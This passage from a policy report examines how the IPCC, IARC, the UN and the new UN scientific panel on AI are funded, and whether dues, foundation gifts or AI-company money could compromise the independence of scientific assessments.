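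The three countries' worry about conditions is reasonable, and IPBES bars donors from steering its work for the same reason. But a panel without its own account is hardly more independent, because it has to rely on UNEP and whichever governments pay for the next meeting. None of the three countries appears among the donors to the negotiations. They may have wanted stronger safeguards, or to slow the panel down. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin leaves open whether the session failed because of geopolitics, economic interests or a wish to hold back pollution science.

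Switzerland's funding did not secure the panel's secretariat for Geneva, where Switzerland wanted it. The country accounted for more than a third of the money that donors had given or pledged for the negotiations by October 2024. Kenya, which is not among the listed donors, wanted the secretariat in Nairobi. The panel did not choose either city.

The chair called an informal meeting in Bangkok in October 2026 to work on the rules of procedure, and 90 member governments took part. As of early December, the first session had not resumed. The interim secretariat planned to brief members on 14 December about the next steps, according to Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting*.

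### The cancer agency and the US Congress

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) in Lyon is a better test of whether dues are safer, because American politicians threatened its funding over one of its findings. IARC is part of the World Health Organization (WHO). Most of its work is original research, but its Monographs programme produces assessments, in which outside experts review the published studies on a chemical, a job or a habit and judge how strong the evidence is that it can cause cancer.

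About 30 states have chosen to join IARC, and each must pay annual dues. The same states sit on its Governing Council, which sets a budget every two years. Dues came to roughly €22 million a year around 2020. The states divide most of the bill equally and the rest by ability to pay, so the United States, the largest payer, has owed less than a tenth. Losing the US dues would hurt the agency but wouldn't force it to close.

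In March 2015 IARC classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Thousands of Americans with cancer later sued Monsanto, which had developed it. In 2016 Jason Chaffetz, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to explain why it gave IARC grants. In December 2017 Lamar Smith, chair of the House science committee, warned IARC's director, Christopher Wild, that the committee might question further federal spending on the Monographs. The committee held a hearing two months later. Wild declined to send a witness and defended the agency's work in writing.

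IARC kept the classification despite the threats, and Congress does not appear to have cut off the dues or the grants in response. In 2019 IARC revised the general rules for its evaluations for the first time since 2006. It is hard to tell whether the threats influenced that revision, which was arguably due anyway.

Chaffetz went after the grants, which were the easier target because NIH could have stopped them without the United States leaving IARC or breaking any obligation to it. An NIH institute had helped to pay for the Monographs since the 1980s through voluntary, earmarked contributions. Although IARC was funded mainly by dues, its most controversial programme depended partly on grants from one government.

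IARC's success is therefore only modest evidence for dues. The critics controlled committees in one house of Congress, and the officials who paid the dues did not act on their demands, so we don't know what would have happened if the US government had withheld the money. Still, the dues made retaliation harder. To stop paying, the United States would have had to default or leave IARC, and either would have affected cancer research unrelated to glyphosate.

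The more serious danger came in January 2025, when President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, chiefly over its handling of the COVID-19 pandemic. The withdrawal took effect a year later, and the United States left about $260 million in WHO dues for 2024 and 2025 unpaid. Only WHO members can join IARC, so the withdrawal also put American payments to the cancer agency in doubt, even though IARC has its own dues and the dispute had little to do with cancer.

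### Unpaid dues at the United Nations

The UN's regular budget is the largest example of this problem. The General Assembly sets each country's share, mainly by the size of its economy, and caps it at 22%. The United States' share is at the cap, and China's is 20%. On the concentration index, the UN has the equivalent of about ten equal payers, only slightly more than the IPCC's 8.7 in 2024. Compulsory dues spread the bill over every member, but most members owe so little that the total still depends on a few large economies.

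In January 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" unless states paid in full and on time or changed the UN's financial rules, according to Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes*. States had ended 2025 with a record $1.57 billion in unpaid dues, more than 40% of that year's budget. By early February 2026 the United States owed about $2.2 billion, including its bill for the new year, or over 95% of all unpaid dues. It paid about $160 million later that month.

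Washington was willing to give the UN money for purposes it had chosen. The Trump administration had promised funds for humanitarian relief in 2026, and both houses of Congress had agreed to fund UN programmes that the White House wanted to eliminate. Devex reports that these commitments fell far short of solving the cash crisis. The UN can't simply spend relief money on translators in New York. A government that prefers to choose what it supports also has a reason to give voluntarily before it pays its dues.

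The legal penalty for late payment is weak. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state can lose its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal the dues it owed for the previous two full years. The UN can't seize money or charge interest. A large payer can therefore withhold a full year's dues and pay some of them later without losing its vote. But the UN has to freeze hiring or cancel meetings as soon as cash runs short.

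The rules on unspent money make the shortage worse. Suppose the UN has a budget of $100 million and a state that owes $22 million doesn't pay, so the UN can spend only $78 million. Under the rules in force in January 2026, the UN must treat the other $22 million as unspent and credit it to member states, which lowers their future bills even though the UN never received the money. This was one of the rules Guterres wanted to change.

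The Assembly had already approved a 2026 budget of $3.4 billion, which was $270 million, or about 7%, less than in 2025 and eliminated some 2,900 posts. Such cuts could affect the UN panel on AI through the offices that lend it staff, even if no government objects to the panel.

Governments will still agree to raise dues when they value a body enough. In mid-2025 nearly 200 countries approved a core budget of €81.5 million for the UN climate convention for 2026 and 2027, 10% more than for the previous two years, with a larger share from China. Abnett notes in *Countries agree 10% increase for UN climate budget* that other UN agencies were making deep cuts at the time. But the convention's secretariat still has to collect the money, and late payments have already left it short.

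### If the IPCC charged dues

The IPCC's full programme will cost an average of CHF 8.23 million a year from 2026 to 2029. If its members shared that cost on the UN's current scale, their bills would look very different from their past gifts:

| Country | UN share | Yearly dues, CHF million | Given to the IPCC trust fund, 1989 to June 2025, CHF million |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 1.81 | 53.4 |
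| China | 20% | 1.65 | 0.29 |
| Germany | 5.7% | 0.47 | 12.1 |
| France | 3.9% | 0.32 | 11.3 |
| Brazil | 1.4% | 0.12 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.2% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| India | 1.1% | 0.09 | 0 |

China would see the largest change, owing almost six times as much each year as it has given in total over more than three decades. Brazil and India would have to pay for the first time. Most poor countries would owe a few hundred francs or less. Nobody would have to write to governments each July asking for larger gifts, and no donor could fund one working group but not another.

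Dues would do much less to reduce the dependence on the United States. It would owe CHF 1.81 million, more than the CHF 1.38 million a year it gave under President Biden. If the United States refused to pay, the IPCC would lose 22% of its expected income, compared with the 27% it supplied in 2024. If China also refused, the IPCC would lose 42%. The IPCC would need a large reserve with or without dues, and, unlike the UN, it would have to be free to keep unspent money.

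Compulsory dues would not have prevented the dispute of October 2026 either, because governments would still have had to agree on a budget before the secretariat could spend anything. Dues might have made the dispute more bitter, because China and Saudi Arabia could have argued that paying entitled them to more say over the timetable. Both countries would also have to agree to the dues, and they have little reason to pay for something they now get almost free.

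The UN panel on AI could more easily move to dues, because the General Assembly could vote to add its costs to the regular budget. A rough estimate puts those costs at $875,000 a year, of which the United States would pay about $190,000. The panel would no longer rely on four donors to make its work possible. However, the Assembly's budget committee would examine its spending every year, and the United States, which voted against the panel's appointments, could use those reviews to press for cuts.

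## Can foundations and companies pay without damaging independence?

Foundations can probably pay for part of an assessment without damaging its independence if they have little to gain or lose from the findings. AI companies are much riskier donors, because a critical report could reduce their sales or lead to stricter regulation. Foundations that own shares in AI companies are harder to judge. The Omidyar Network, for example, supports the UN panel and bought shares in the AI developer Anthropic in 2024.

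### Why private money is tempting

Assessment bodies need very little money by the AI industry's standards, and governments are becoming less reliable donors. Anthropic reached a record value of $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026 (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at that price. A thousandth of 1% of the fund would be about $750,000, enough to cover most of the roughly $875,000 that the UN panel may cost in a year.

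Anthropic's seven founders also say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the value of the company's charitable plans depends on its share price. Many employees who might become donors cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Other private funding depends on the same companies. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of grants from Coefficient Giving, a large US funder of AI safety work, was waiting on two AI companies' stock market listings. If AI shares fell sharply, many of these donors would have less to give at the same time. The funding of an assessment body with ten such donors would therefore be less diversified than the concentration index suggests.

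Some people in philanthropy want foundations to do more than fill gaps left by governments. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, urged foundations to set up an international AI body themselves. Anamitra Deb was a senior executive at the Omidyar Network, which a year later gave money to the UN trust fund that supports the panel.

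### How the risk depends on the donor

| Support | What the donor could gain or lose from the findings | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from an AI company | Sales, share price, regulation | The body avoids upsetting the company |
| Cash from a foundation without AI holdings | Attention for its causes | The body favours subjects the foundation cares about |
| Cash from a foundation with AI holdings | Attention for its causes and the value of its investments | Both of the above |
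| Staff, computing or model access from an AI company | Same as for company cash | The company affects the text or the evidence directly |

A company's gift could be trivial to the company but vital to the body that receives it. Suppose an AI developer gives $200,000 a year to a panel that costs $875,000. If the developer withdrew, the panel would lose almost a quarter of its budget. A finding that the developer's safety measures don't work could cost the developer far more than the gift. The panel's staff would understand this even if the developer never threatened them.

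Taking money from several competing companies would solve only part of the problem. Each developer would welcome a finding that a rival's model was unsafe, so the donors' interests would partly cancel out when the panel compared products. But the companies may well all want the same answer on whether governments should regulate the most advanced models, or on who should pay for the damage those models cause.

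A foundation with no stake in the industry is a safer donor. The Trottier Family Foundation, one of the IPCC's few private donors, had no obvious way to profit from a finding about the climate. Foundations do have causes, however, and one that cares about jobs or children's safety might hope for a chapter on them. This can distort an assessment, but readers can usually see this kind of distortion from the table of contents.

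The OpenAI Foundation is at the other extreme, because its wealth is mainly a stake in OpenAI. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on the foundation's plans to give away $1 billion. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the magazine that people should ask whether OpenAI's products, as well as its wealth, served humanity. If the foundation paid for an assessment of AI, its gift would be hard to distinguish from one by the company.

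### Help that isn't cash

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would spend $150 million on a programme that places coaches in US nonprofits to help them use AI. In *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, Gamboa (2026) cites the objection that "the fox can’t guard the henhouse". An assessment body that accepted such a coach would probably get useful help with sorting papers or checking references, but an employee of a company it assesses would be working beside its drafters.

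Assessment bodies can more easily do without free computing, because they do no new research and so need little more than ordinary subscriptions, which they can buy at the normal price.

Unlike money, access to models and internal data can come only from the developers. The panel and the Safety Report review tests run by other people, who often depend on the developers. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN panel warns about companies assessing their own systems, yet bases many of its claims about what AI can do on evidence from developers or groups close to them. Refusing industry money would not end this reliance on developers.

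In climate science, too, companies have contributed by paying salaries. ExxonMobil employed a scientist who helped write several IPCC reports. This gave the IPCC expertise it would have struggled to find elsewhere, and the scientist was one author among hundreds. The risk to independence is greater in a small secretariat, where one person on loan may draft much of the text.

### The Omidyar Network and the UN panel

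The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the Omidyar Network Fund, a charity, among its donors. The fund is part of the Omidyar Network, which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up in 2004. The network consists of the charity and a limited liability company, according to the Wikipedia article *Omidyar Network*.

The amount the charity gave for the panel is not public. The best clue is the $400,000 it paid into the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund in 2025, though some of that may have gone to other work.

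The charity has assets of $382.5 million and gives away $37.7 million a year, according to Kindora's *Omidyar Network Fund*, a profile based on US tax filings. The $400,000 was about 1% of its annual giving, but 28% of what the trust fund received in 2025. It was also four times the charity's median grant of $100,000. The charity gave more to another UN project, a digital centre at the UN Economic Commission for Africa, which received $1.8 million in 2024 and 2025.

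In early 2024, the Omidyar Network bought just under 50,000 Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was selling its stake to repay creditors (Omidyar Network, 2024). The Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation also bought shares in the sale. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* puts the Omidyar Network's payment at $1.5 million, Ford's at $5 million and Nathan Cummings's at $1 million. The three together bought less than 1% of the shares in the $884 million sale.

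The three foundations got no special rights with the shares. They hoped to talk to Anthropic regularly as investors, and Mike Kubzansky, the Omidyar Network's chief executive, said their main request was for workers to have a say when employers introduce AI. Kubzansky said of the influence such a small stake would bring, "We’re under no illusions." All three said they were prepared to sell if Anthropic failed to live up to its stated values.

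The stake was tiny at the time but may not be now. Investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion in early 2024, and its value had risen more than 80-fold by the time it listed. Anthropic has issued many new shares since, but even if that halved the gain on each old share, the Omidyar Network's stake would be worth about $60 million, more than the charity gives away in a year.

This assumes that the network kept the shares, which it does not appear to have confirmed. It is also unclear whether the charity or the limited liability company bought them. The network said in 2024 that its investments in AI would grow with the industry, so it may have other AI investments. Any personal holdings Pierre Omidyar has in AI companies do not seem to be public.

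The charity's grants make it unlikely that it supports the panel to protect Anthropic's share price. It gave $300,000 in 2025 to the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose researchers often criticise large AI companies, and $250,000 to the Associated Press to investigate the effects of generative AI. It has also funded Tech Policy Press, which published the article by Tucker and colleagues complaining about the panel's donors. There is no public evidence that the charity has tried to influence the panel, but if it has, it more likely encouraged attention to workers, competition and public digital systems, the subjects it usually funds.

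A $60 million interest would still be worth declaring. The UN could ask the Omidyar Network what it owns and publish the answer next to the amount of the gift.

### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September 2026 the British news site Byline Times published an investigation into the panel's links with the industry. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest and that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic.

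An acknowledgement of this kind could refer to something as limited as a member owning shares in an AI company, which is a conflict of interest even if the member declares it and takes no part in the relevant discussion. According to the United Nations, Guterres told the panel's members at the start of their work that conflict-of-interest safeguards would help keep their advice impartial, so the UN had expected some conflicts from the beginning. An undeclared interest, or a change to the report that benefited a donor, would be far more serious. The UN does not appear to have published a fuller statement, and no other outlet seems to have confirmed the findings independently.

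Public information supports part of the claim. The Omidyar Network has given to the panel and bought $1.5 million of shares in Anthropic, but it bought them from FTX, so the money went to FTX's creditors rather than to Anthropic. Donors to another organisation led by Bengio, the panel's co-chair, invested directly in the company.

That organisation is LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI. It started with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Other investors in that round included Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune has provided most of Open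 Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit.

These donors gave to LawZero's research, and there is no sign that any of the money paid for the panel's report or the Safety Report. The donors could profit if Anthropic grows, but several of them have spent years funding people who warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic. So a critic could suspect them of wanting the panel either to play down the risks or to exaggerate them, but neither suspicion is evidence about what the panel's 40 members wrote.

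Mila, which held the UK's contracts for the Safety Report, gets much of its money from the governments of Canada and Quebec. In 2017 Canada announced C$125 million for a national AI strategy, money that Mila shares with institutes in Toronto and Edmonton. Companies also pay, including Google, which in 2016 gave Bengio's institute C$4.5 million over three years. Mila's partners have included Microsoft and Samsung. Mila says its people also contributed to the UN panel's report.

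Google's gift therefore came to C$1.5 million a year, slightly more than the UK later paid for the second Safety Report. The gift supported research and training many years before the report existed, so it is weak evidence that Google influenced the report. It would be hard to find a leading AI institute that has never taken money from the industry, and excluding all those that have would also exclude many of the people best able to judge the technology.

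### What the rules allow

The UN screens private donors mainly to protect its reputation. Its guidelines on working with business, revised in 2015, rule out companies that are under Security Council sanctions, make landmines or cluster bombs, or are complicit in human rights abuses. They also require UN offices to preserve their independence and avoid giving any company an unfair advantage.

An AI developer could pass these tests easily. They show whether a company is generally a respectable partner, but a respectable company may still have a great deal to lose from a particular finding. General Assembly resolution 79/325 invited companies to contribute but did not add a stricter test for the panel.

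The World Health Organization, also part of the UN system, has a rule that fits assessments better. Under the framework its members adopted in 2016, it may not use company money for "normative" work, such as writing guidelines and setting standards. Companies may fund other work, but not so much that a programme depends on their money. A drug company can therefore help pay for some health programmes, but not for guidelines on whether doctors should prescribe its drugs.

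The IPCC has avoided the problem mostly by taking almost no private money for its trust fund. Some foundations, including Prince Albert II of Monaco's, have instead supported a scholarship programme that the IPCC started with its 2007 Nobel Peace Prize money. The programme helps young researchers from developing countries and does not pay for the reports. If a sponsor left, the IPCC could offer fewer scholarships, but its funding for author meetings would not change.

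Member governments set the conflict-of-interest rules at the IPCC and IPBES, as Oweke notes in the Council on Foreign Relations article, and IPBES also does not let private money exceed public money. It is less clear who would write such rules for the UN panel, because the resolution that created it did not settle who decides its procedures. The Assembly could adopt a gift policy itself, but until it does, the officials who raise the money have to decide which donors are acceptable.

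### A much larger fund with seats for donors

In July 2025 Guterres proposed a fund in which private donors would have more power. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would help countries with little AI capacity obtain computing power, data and training, but would not pay for the panel.

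Donors would sit on the fund's steering committee with UN bodies and representatives of recipient countries. Independent technical panels would assess investments, and an advisory group would let smaller donors and civil society comment "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". The UN would publish contributions and decisions. By contrast, the steering committee of the trust fund that supports the panel has no donors.

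A development fund can reasonably give seats to donors, because a company that has built data centres may know whether a plan is realistic. Doing the same in an assessment body would be much harder to defend, since that company could vote on the budget for a study of its own products.

The proposal also covers help in kind. Companies could provide services at cost or below the market price "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". The UN's example is computing credits. A country that trains its engineers on one company's free credits may later find it expensive to switch to another. In July 2026, Tech Policy Press published a related criticism that private investment can increase a country's AI capacity while leaving it dependent on foreign chips, cloud services and models.

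The fund could affect the panel indirectly. ODET, the UN office that coordinates the panel's secretariat, contributed to the proposal. If it also had to raise money for the fund, it would be asking AI companies for millions of dollars while helping to organise an assessment of their products. A policy against company gifts to the panel would not remove that conflict, so the UN would have to give the fundraising to a different office.

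### Refusing, pooling or taxing

The simplest policy is to refuse all company money. These bodies cost so little that a single medium-sized government could replace a company's gift. Refusal also protects true findings, because many readers would dismiss a company-funded panel's conclusion that a risk was small, even if the evidence for it was excellent.

One objection is that governments have interests too. Several want their own AI companies to succeed, and the UK government hopes that AI will bring economic growth. But governments usually have other concerns, such as public safety and jobs, and the interests of 193 states conflict more than those of a few developers. A better objection is that refusing money can do harm. If the panel had to cancel its only in-person meeting as a result, members from poorer countries with bad internet connections would probably lose most.

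An assessment body can consult companies without taking their money. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommends one advisory council for AI developers and companies that use AI, and another for civil society. The paper would also allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. Three could be a lot in a small group, but companies would at least not be paying for the whole group's work.

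People who would accept industry money often suggest a blind pool. Companies and foundations would pay into one account, and an independent manager would pass the money on without telling the experts who the donors were. Foundations already use something similar without the secrecy. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a separate charity, manages the pooled fund of Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that includes Omidyar Network.

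A pooled fund stops a donor from paying for a single chapter or withdrawing money from it. Hiding the donors' names from the experts is more difficult, because resolution 79/325 requires contributions to the panel to be public, and any expert could look them up. The UN could publish the names only after each report, but readers and journalists would then have no chance to object while the experts were working. Secrecy would also achieve little if all the likely donors were well-known AI companies, because the experts would know what kind of finding the donors wanted without knowing which of them had paid.

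Under the proposed Global Fund for AI, large technology platforms would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At the lower rate, $8.75 billion of transactions would raise $875,000, enough to fund the UN panel for a year. The UN describes the contribution as voluntary, so a company could stop paying as easily as it could cancel any other gift, whereas a compulsory levy would remove that choice.

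The UN compares its idea to the airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. France and several other countries required the charge by law, and airlines collected it from passengers. A similar law for AI companies would protect an assessment's independence much better than a voluntary scheme, but governments would have to pass it. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, opposes the UN panel and would probably refuse.

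Even a compulsory charge can give an industry some influence. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the US Food and Drug Administration's work on new medicines. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance targets with the industry. An AI levy would be safer if a government collected it with other taxes and never had to bargain with the companies over the assessment body's work.

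The UN panel is far too small to justify the trouble of a new international tax. A government that already charges AI companies for supervision could instead add a fraction of a percent to that charge and pass the money to the panel. The companies could lobby for a lower charge, but none could stop paying because it objected to a chapter.

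## Does the payer influence what an assessment says?

Payers clearly influence which topics an organisation works on and how much it can produce. There is much less evidence that payers change findings, except where companies pay for research on their own products. At the IPCC, the governments that approve summaries line by line have far more control over the text than donors do. Neither AI body has line-by-line government approval, so money matters relatively more to them.

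Losing money can also damage an assessment without changing its findings. The body may have to drop a report, move meetings online, where poorer members struggle to take part, or close. All the cuts the IPCC considered in 2026 were of this kind. This harm happens even if the donor has no opinion about the science, and it is much easier to observe than a softened conclusion.

### When a payer has leverage

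In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik explained how outsiders gain power over an organisation by supplying what it needs. Under their resource dependence theory, a supplier has strong leverage when the resource is vital, the supplier controls it and the organisation has no substitute. The leverage is weaker if the supplier needs the organisation just as much.

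| Body and payer | Is the resource vital? | Does the payer control it? | Is there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report: UK | Yes, both cash and secretariat | Yes, with a new decision for each edition | Easy to find for the cash, slow for the staff |
| UN panel: its four donors | Yes, for meetings | Each controls its own gift | Probably, because the sums are small |
| IPCC: United States in 2017 | Partly | Yes | Yes, other donors |
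| IPCC: United States in 2025 | Partly | Yes | Savings, for two or three years |

The UK comes closest to meeting all three conditions, but its need for Yoshua Bengio's reputation limits what it can demand. ODET, the office that coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, may have more leverage over the panel than any donor. Another government could replace a gift from Japan or Spain within months, but the panel cannot choose a different UN office to organise its work.

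The IPCC's most important resource is its authors' unpaid time. Hundreds of universities and institutes supply that time, so no single employer could stop a report. The IPCC therefore depends much less on any one payer than one would conclude from its trust fund accounts.

### Threatening to stop

Once the United States had stopped funding the IPCC, it could no longer threaten to withhold money, though it could offer to resume payments. There appears to be no public record of it making such an offer in exchange for a different finding. The cancer agency IARC did face threats over its classification of glyphosate, but kept the classification.

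The IPCC's sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023, allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because the United States paid nothing in 2017 and much less than usual for the next three years. If the IPCC's work had depended on American approval, its scope, participation or conclusions might have changed.

The scope of the IPCC's work does not seem to have shrunk. Governments approved the outlines of the three main reports in September 2017, in the middle of the year without American money. The IPCC later published all three, along with three special reports and a final synthesis. The drafts still went through three rounds of review, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023).

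Participation also held up reasonably well. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) reports that the IPCC chose 721 experts from 90 countries out of 2,858 nominees. The report on cutting emissions had 23 authors based in the United States, more than in any other country, even though the US government had reduced its payments. No one appears to have compared attendance by poorer countries' delegates in the fifth and sixth cycles, which would be a better test of what the money bought.

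Hai (2025) compares successive IPCC reports in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* and shows that the IPCC was uncertain in 1990 whether human activity was warming the atmosphere, but called this "unequivocal" by 2021. An administration hostile to climate policy had withheld money for part of the assessment cycle, and the IPCC did not soften its language.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because other donors more than replaced the American money, so the IPCC lost no income. President Biden had also taken office before governments approved the summaries of the three main reports. The science had improved, and the pandemic had changed how everyone worked. The episode shows that the IPCC could lose its largest donor without weakening its central finding when others replaced the money. The current cycle will be a harder test because nobody has replaced the American contribution.

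### Paying for some topics and not others

A donor that cannot change a finding may still be able to decide which subjects receive attention. The best evidence comes from the WHO, where about nine-tenths of income is voluntary and donors earmark nearly all of that.

A study in BMJ Global Health examined all 640 grants, worth $5.5 billion, that the Gates Foundation made to the WHO between 2000 and 2024. According to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*, the foundation gave almost 60% of the money for work on polio. Less than 1% went to non-communicable diseases such as cancer and diabetes, which cause 74% of deaths worldwide. Strengthening health systems received 0.7%, and water and sanitation 0.2%.

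These figures show what the foundation wanted to fund, but not what the WHO would have done without its money. The foundation might otherwise have spent the money on polio through another organisation, which would have left the WHO's other programmes no better off.

*WHO's budgetary allocations and burden of disease* (Stuckler, King and colleagues, 2008) makes a more useful comparison, between the money that donors allocated in WHO budgets from 1994 to 2009 and the money that member states allocated together. Both groups favoured infectious diseases, but donors did so much more strongly. In 2006 and 2007 infectious diseases received 87% of the whole budget. The pattern was similar in Africa, where infectious diseases caused nearly three-quarters of deaths, and in the Western Pacific, where non-communicable diseases caused about the same share.

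The WHO comparison shows that donors and member states, paying for the same organisation, chose different priorities. It does not show that the donors chose badly. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* questions the assumption that health money should be proportional to the burden of disease. A cheap vaccine may save more lives per dollar than an expensive treatment for a more common illness.

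The IPCC has some protection against donor influence because governments approve each report's outline before the authors start. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that the outline contains the chapter titles and indicative points, and that approving it lets governments define the report's mandate. A donor that wanted an extra chapter would have to persuade the other governments to add it. Earmarking can still affect the IPCC's other work. For example, Japan's money has given the emissions inventory unit secure funding for decades, but it doesn't determine what the main reports say about Japan's emissions.

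The UN panel is more exposed to donor influence. Besides its annual report, it can publish short briefs on particular themes, which receive less scientific scrutiny, according to Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. A brief is cheap, quick to produce and easy to match to a donor's interests. If a foundation paid for a meeting on AI and children, the panel might well produce a brief on children before one on, say, military AI. The donor would then have influenced what governments read about that year, even if every sentence in the brief were accurate.

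Earmarking also makes an organisation less efficient. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) compared projects that used earmarked money with projects that relied on core funds. It covered 7,571 projects at the World Bank and four other development organisations, and allowed for differences between countries, sectors and years.

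Heinzel and colleagues found that evaluators rated the World Bank's work on earmarked projects 0.06 points lower than its work on other projects, on a six-point scale. This difference is very small, and they found no similar effect on whether projects achieved their goals. The clearest harm was the cost of supervision, which was about 1.5 times as high for earmarked projects. The researchers attribute this to the extra time staff spend raising money, reporting to donors and managing relations with them.

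The ratings result was statistically significant at only two of the five organisations, the World Bank and the African Development Bank. At one of the other three, earmarked projects did slightly better. The factor of 1.5 may also not apply to assessments, because producing a report is different from building a road or a school. But a secretariat as small as the UN panel's would find extra paperwork hard to absorb, because reporting to donors would leave its staff less time for the panel's own report.

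### Choosing and paying people

Those who pay the experts or the secretariat might expect some loyalty in return. The best test of whether they get it comes from the IPCC, though that test measures nationality and employment rather than donations.

Crippa and Bayer collected all 4,954 comments that governments submitted on the draft summary of the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions. They traced comments to the authors responsible for each passage and checked whether those authors had changed the text. Their main analysis uses about 3,600 comments, each on a single passage. On average, authors acted on 31% of comments, and 8% led to deletions.

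A government did better when more of the responsible authors worked at universities in its own country. The predicted chance of acceptance was 20 percentage points higher when such academics made up about a third of a team than when the team had none. The effect was smaller for a group that included staff of research institutes. It was not statistically significant for authors outside research, who worked for ministries, companies and other international organisations.

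One would expect the opposite if governments were giving orders to their own employees. Crippa and Bayer think academics accommodate their home governments because it helps their careers. Governments appoint scientific advisers and decide which fields of research to fund. In a survey of 225 IPCC authors, two-thirds said that IPCC reports affect national research priorities, and 27% said they took part partly for the chance to shape funding.

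If that explanation is right, the money that matters most at the IPCC is what governments spend on research at home, not what they give to its trust fund. A government could contribute nothing to the IPCC and still have influence. Donations seem to buy little by comparison. The United States has given the trust fund far more than Germany, but authors accepted 37% of comments from each. Australia, a smaller donor than either, had 43% accepted. Three countries are too few to prove much, but there is no sign in these figures that authors reward large donors.

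The pattern may also have a more innocent explanation. A government may write its best comments on subjects where its own scientists are strongest, and those scientists are also likely to have written the relevant passage. The statistical model accounts for some countries writing better comments in general and some passages attracting more changes, but it cannot fully account for a country being especially well informed about particular passages.

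Crippa and Bayer also ran an experiment that removes this problem. They showed IPCC authors six invented passages, each with an invented comment, and randomly varied which government had supposedly sent it. The 167 authors in the analysis were no more likely to accept comments from their own country. The researchers suggest that authors behave differently when a decision is theirs alone and they cannot justify it by referring to a full report. They also calculate that they would have needed about 400 participants to detect an effect of the size they observed, so the experiment neither confirms nor rules out favouritism.

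These results are mildly reassuring about the UK civil servants in the Safety Report's secretariat, because public employment did not by itself make IPCC authors favour their governments. However, the ministry staff at the IPCC were authors, while a secretariat handles every draft and comment.

The UN panel's experts also have employers, and Oweke counts four of the 40 whose main jobs are at large US technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff. These four cannot outvote the other 36, but they may know the most about how the newest models work, and their colleagues may defer to them on the subjects where their employers have most at stake.

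### Setting deadlines

The body that commissions an assessment usually sets its deadline, and donors have little say. The General Assembly set a yearly deadline for the UN panel, and Tucker and colleagues object that this ties the panel to a political calendar it does not control. But the UK both commissions and pays for the Safety Report, so one government can decide when the report appears and how much time its funding covers.

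A short deadline favours evidence that is available quickly, though not obviously the payer's opinions. In AI, this evidence often comes from tests that developers publish alongside a new model. Independent researchers may need many months to check the same claims. A hurried panel could therefore rely more on evidence from industry, even if it has never taken industry money.

A rushed assessment can also leave out disagreement. Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN panel for presenting a broad consensus and noting only that no member endorses every point. Describing who disagrees and why takes longer than writing a sentence everyone can tolerate, so lack of time may explain the problem as well as any wish to avoid controversy.

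### Softening a finding before anyone asks

Authors may also weaken a sentence because they expect the payer to dislike it. This can happen without a threat, and the author may not think of the change as a concession. A writer can nearly always find a respectable scientific reason to call a risk "possible" instead of "likely".

There seems to be no direct evidence of this at either AI body. How reassuring that is depends on how often self-censorship would leave a trace. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that writers softened a finding to please a funder. If such softening comes to light only one time in ten, hearing nothing should reduce the estimate to about 18%:

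(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.18

Now suppose the reader starts with the same 20% suspicion, this time that officials ordered a deletion after dozens of reviewers had seen the draft. If such an order had an 80% chance of coming to light, the absence of complaints should reduce the estimate to about 5%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the lack of a scandal is good evidence against crude interference but very poor evidence against caution.

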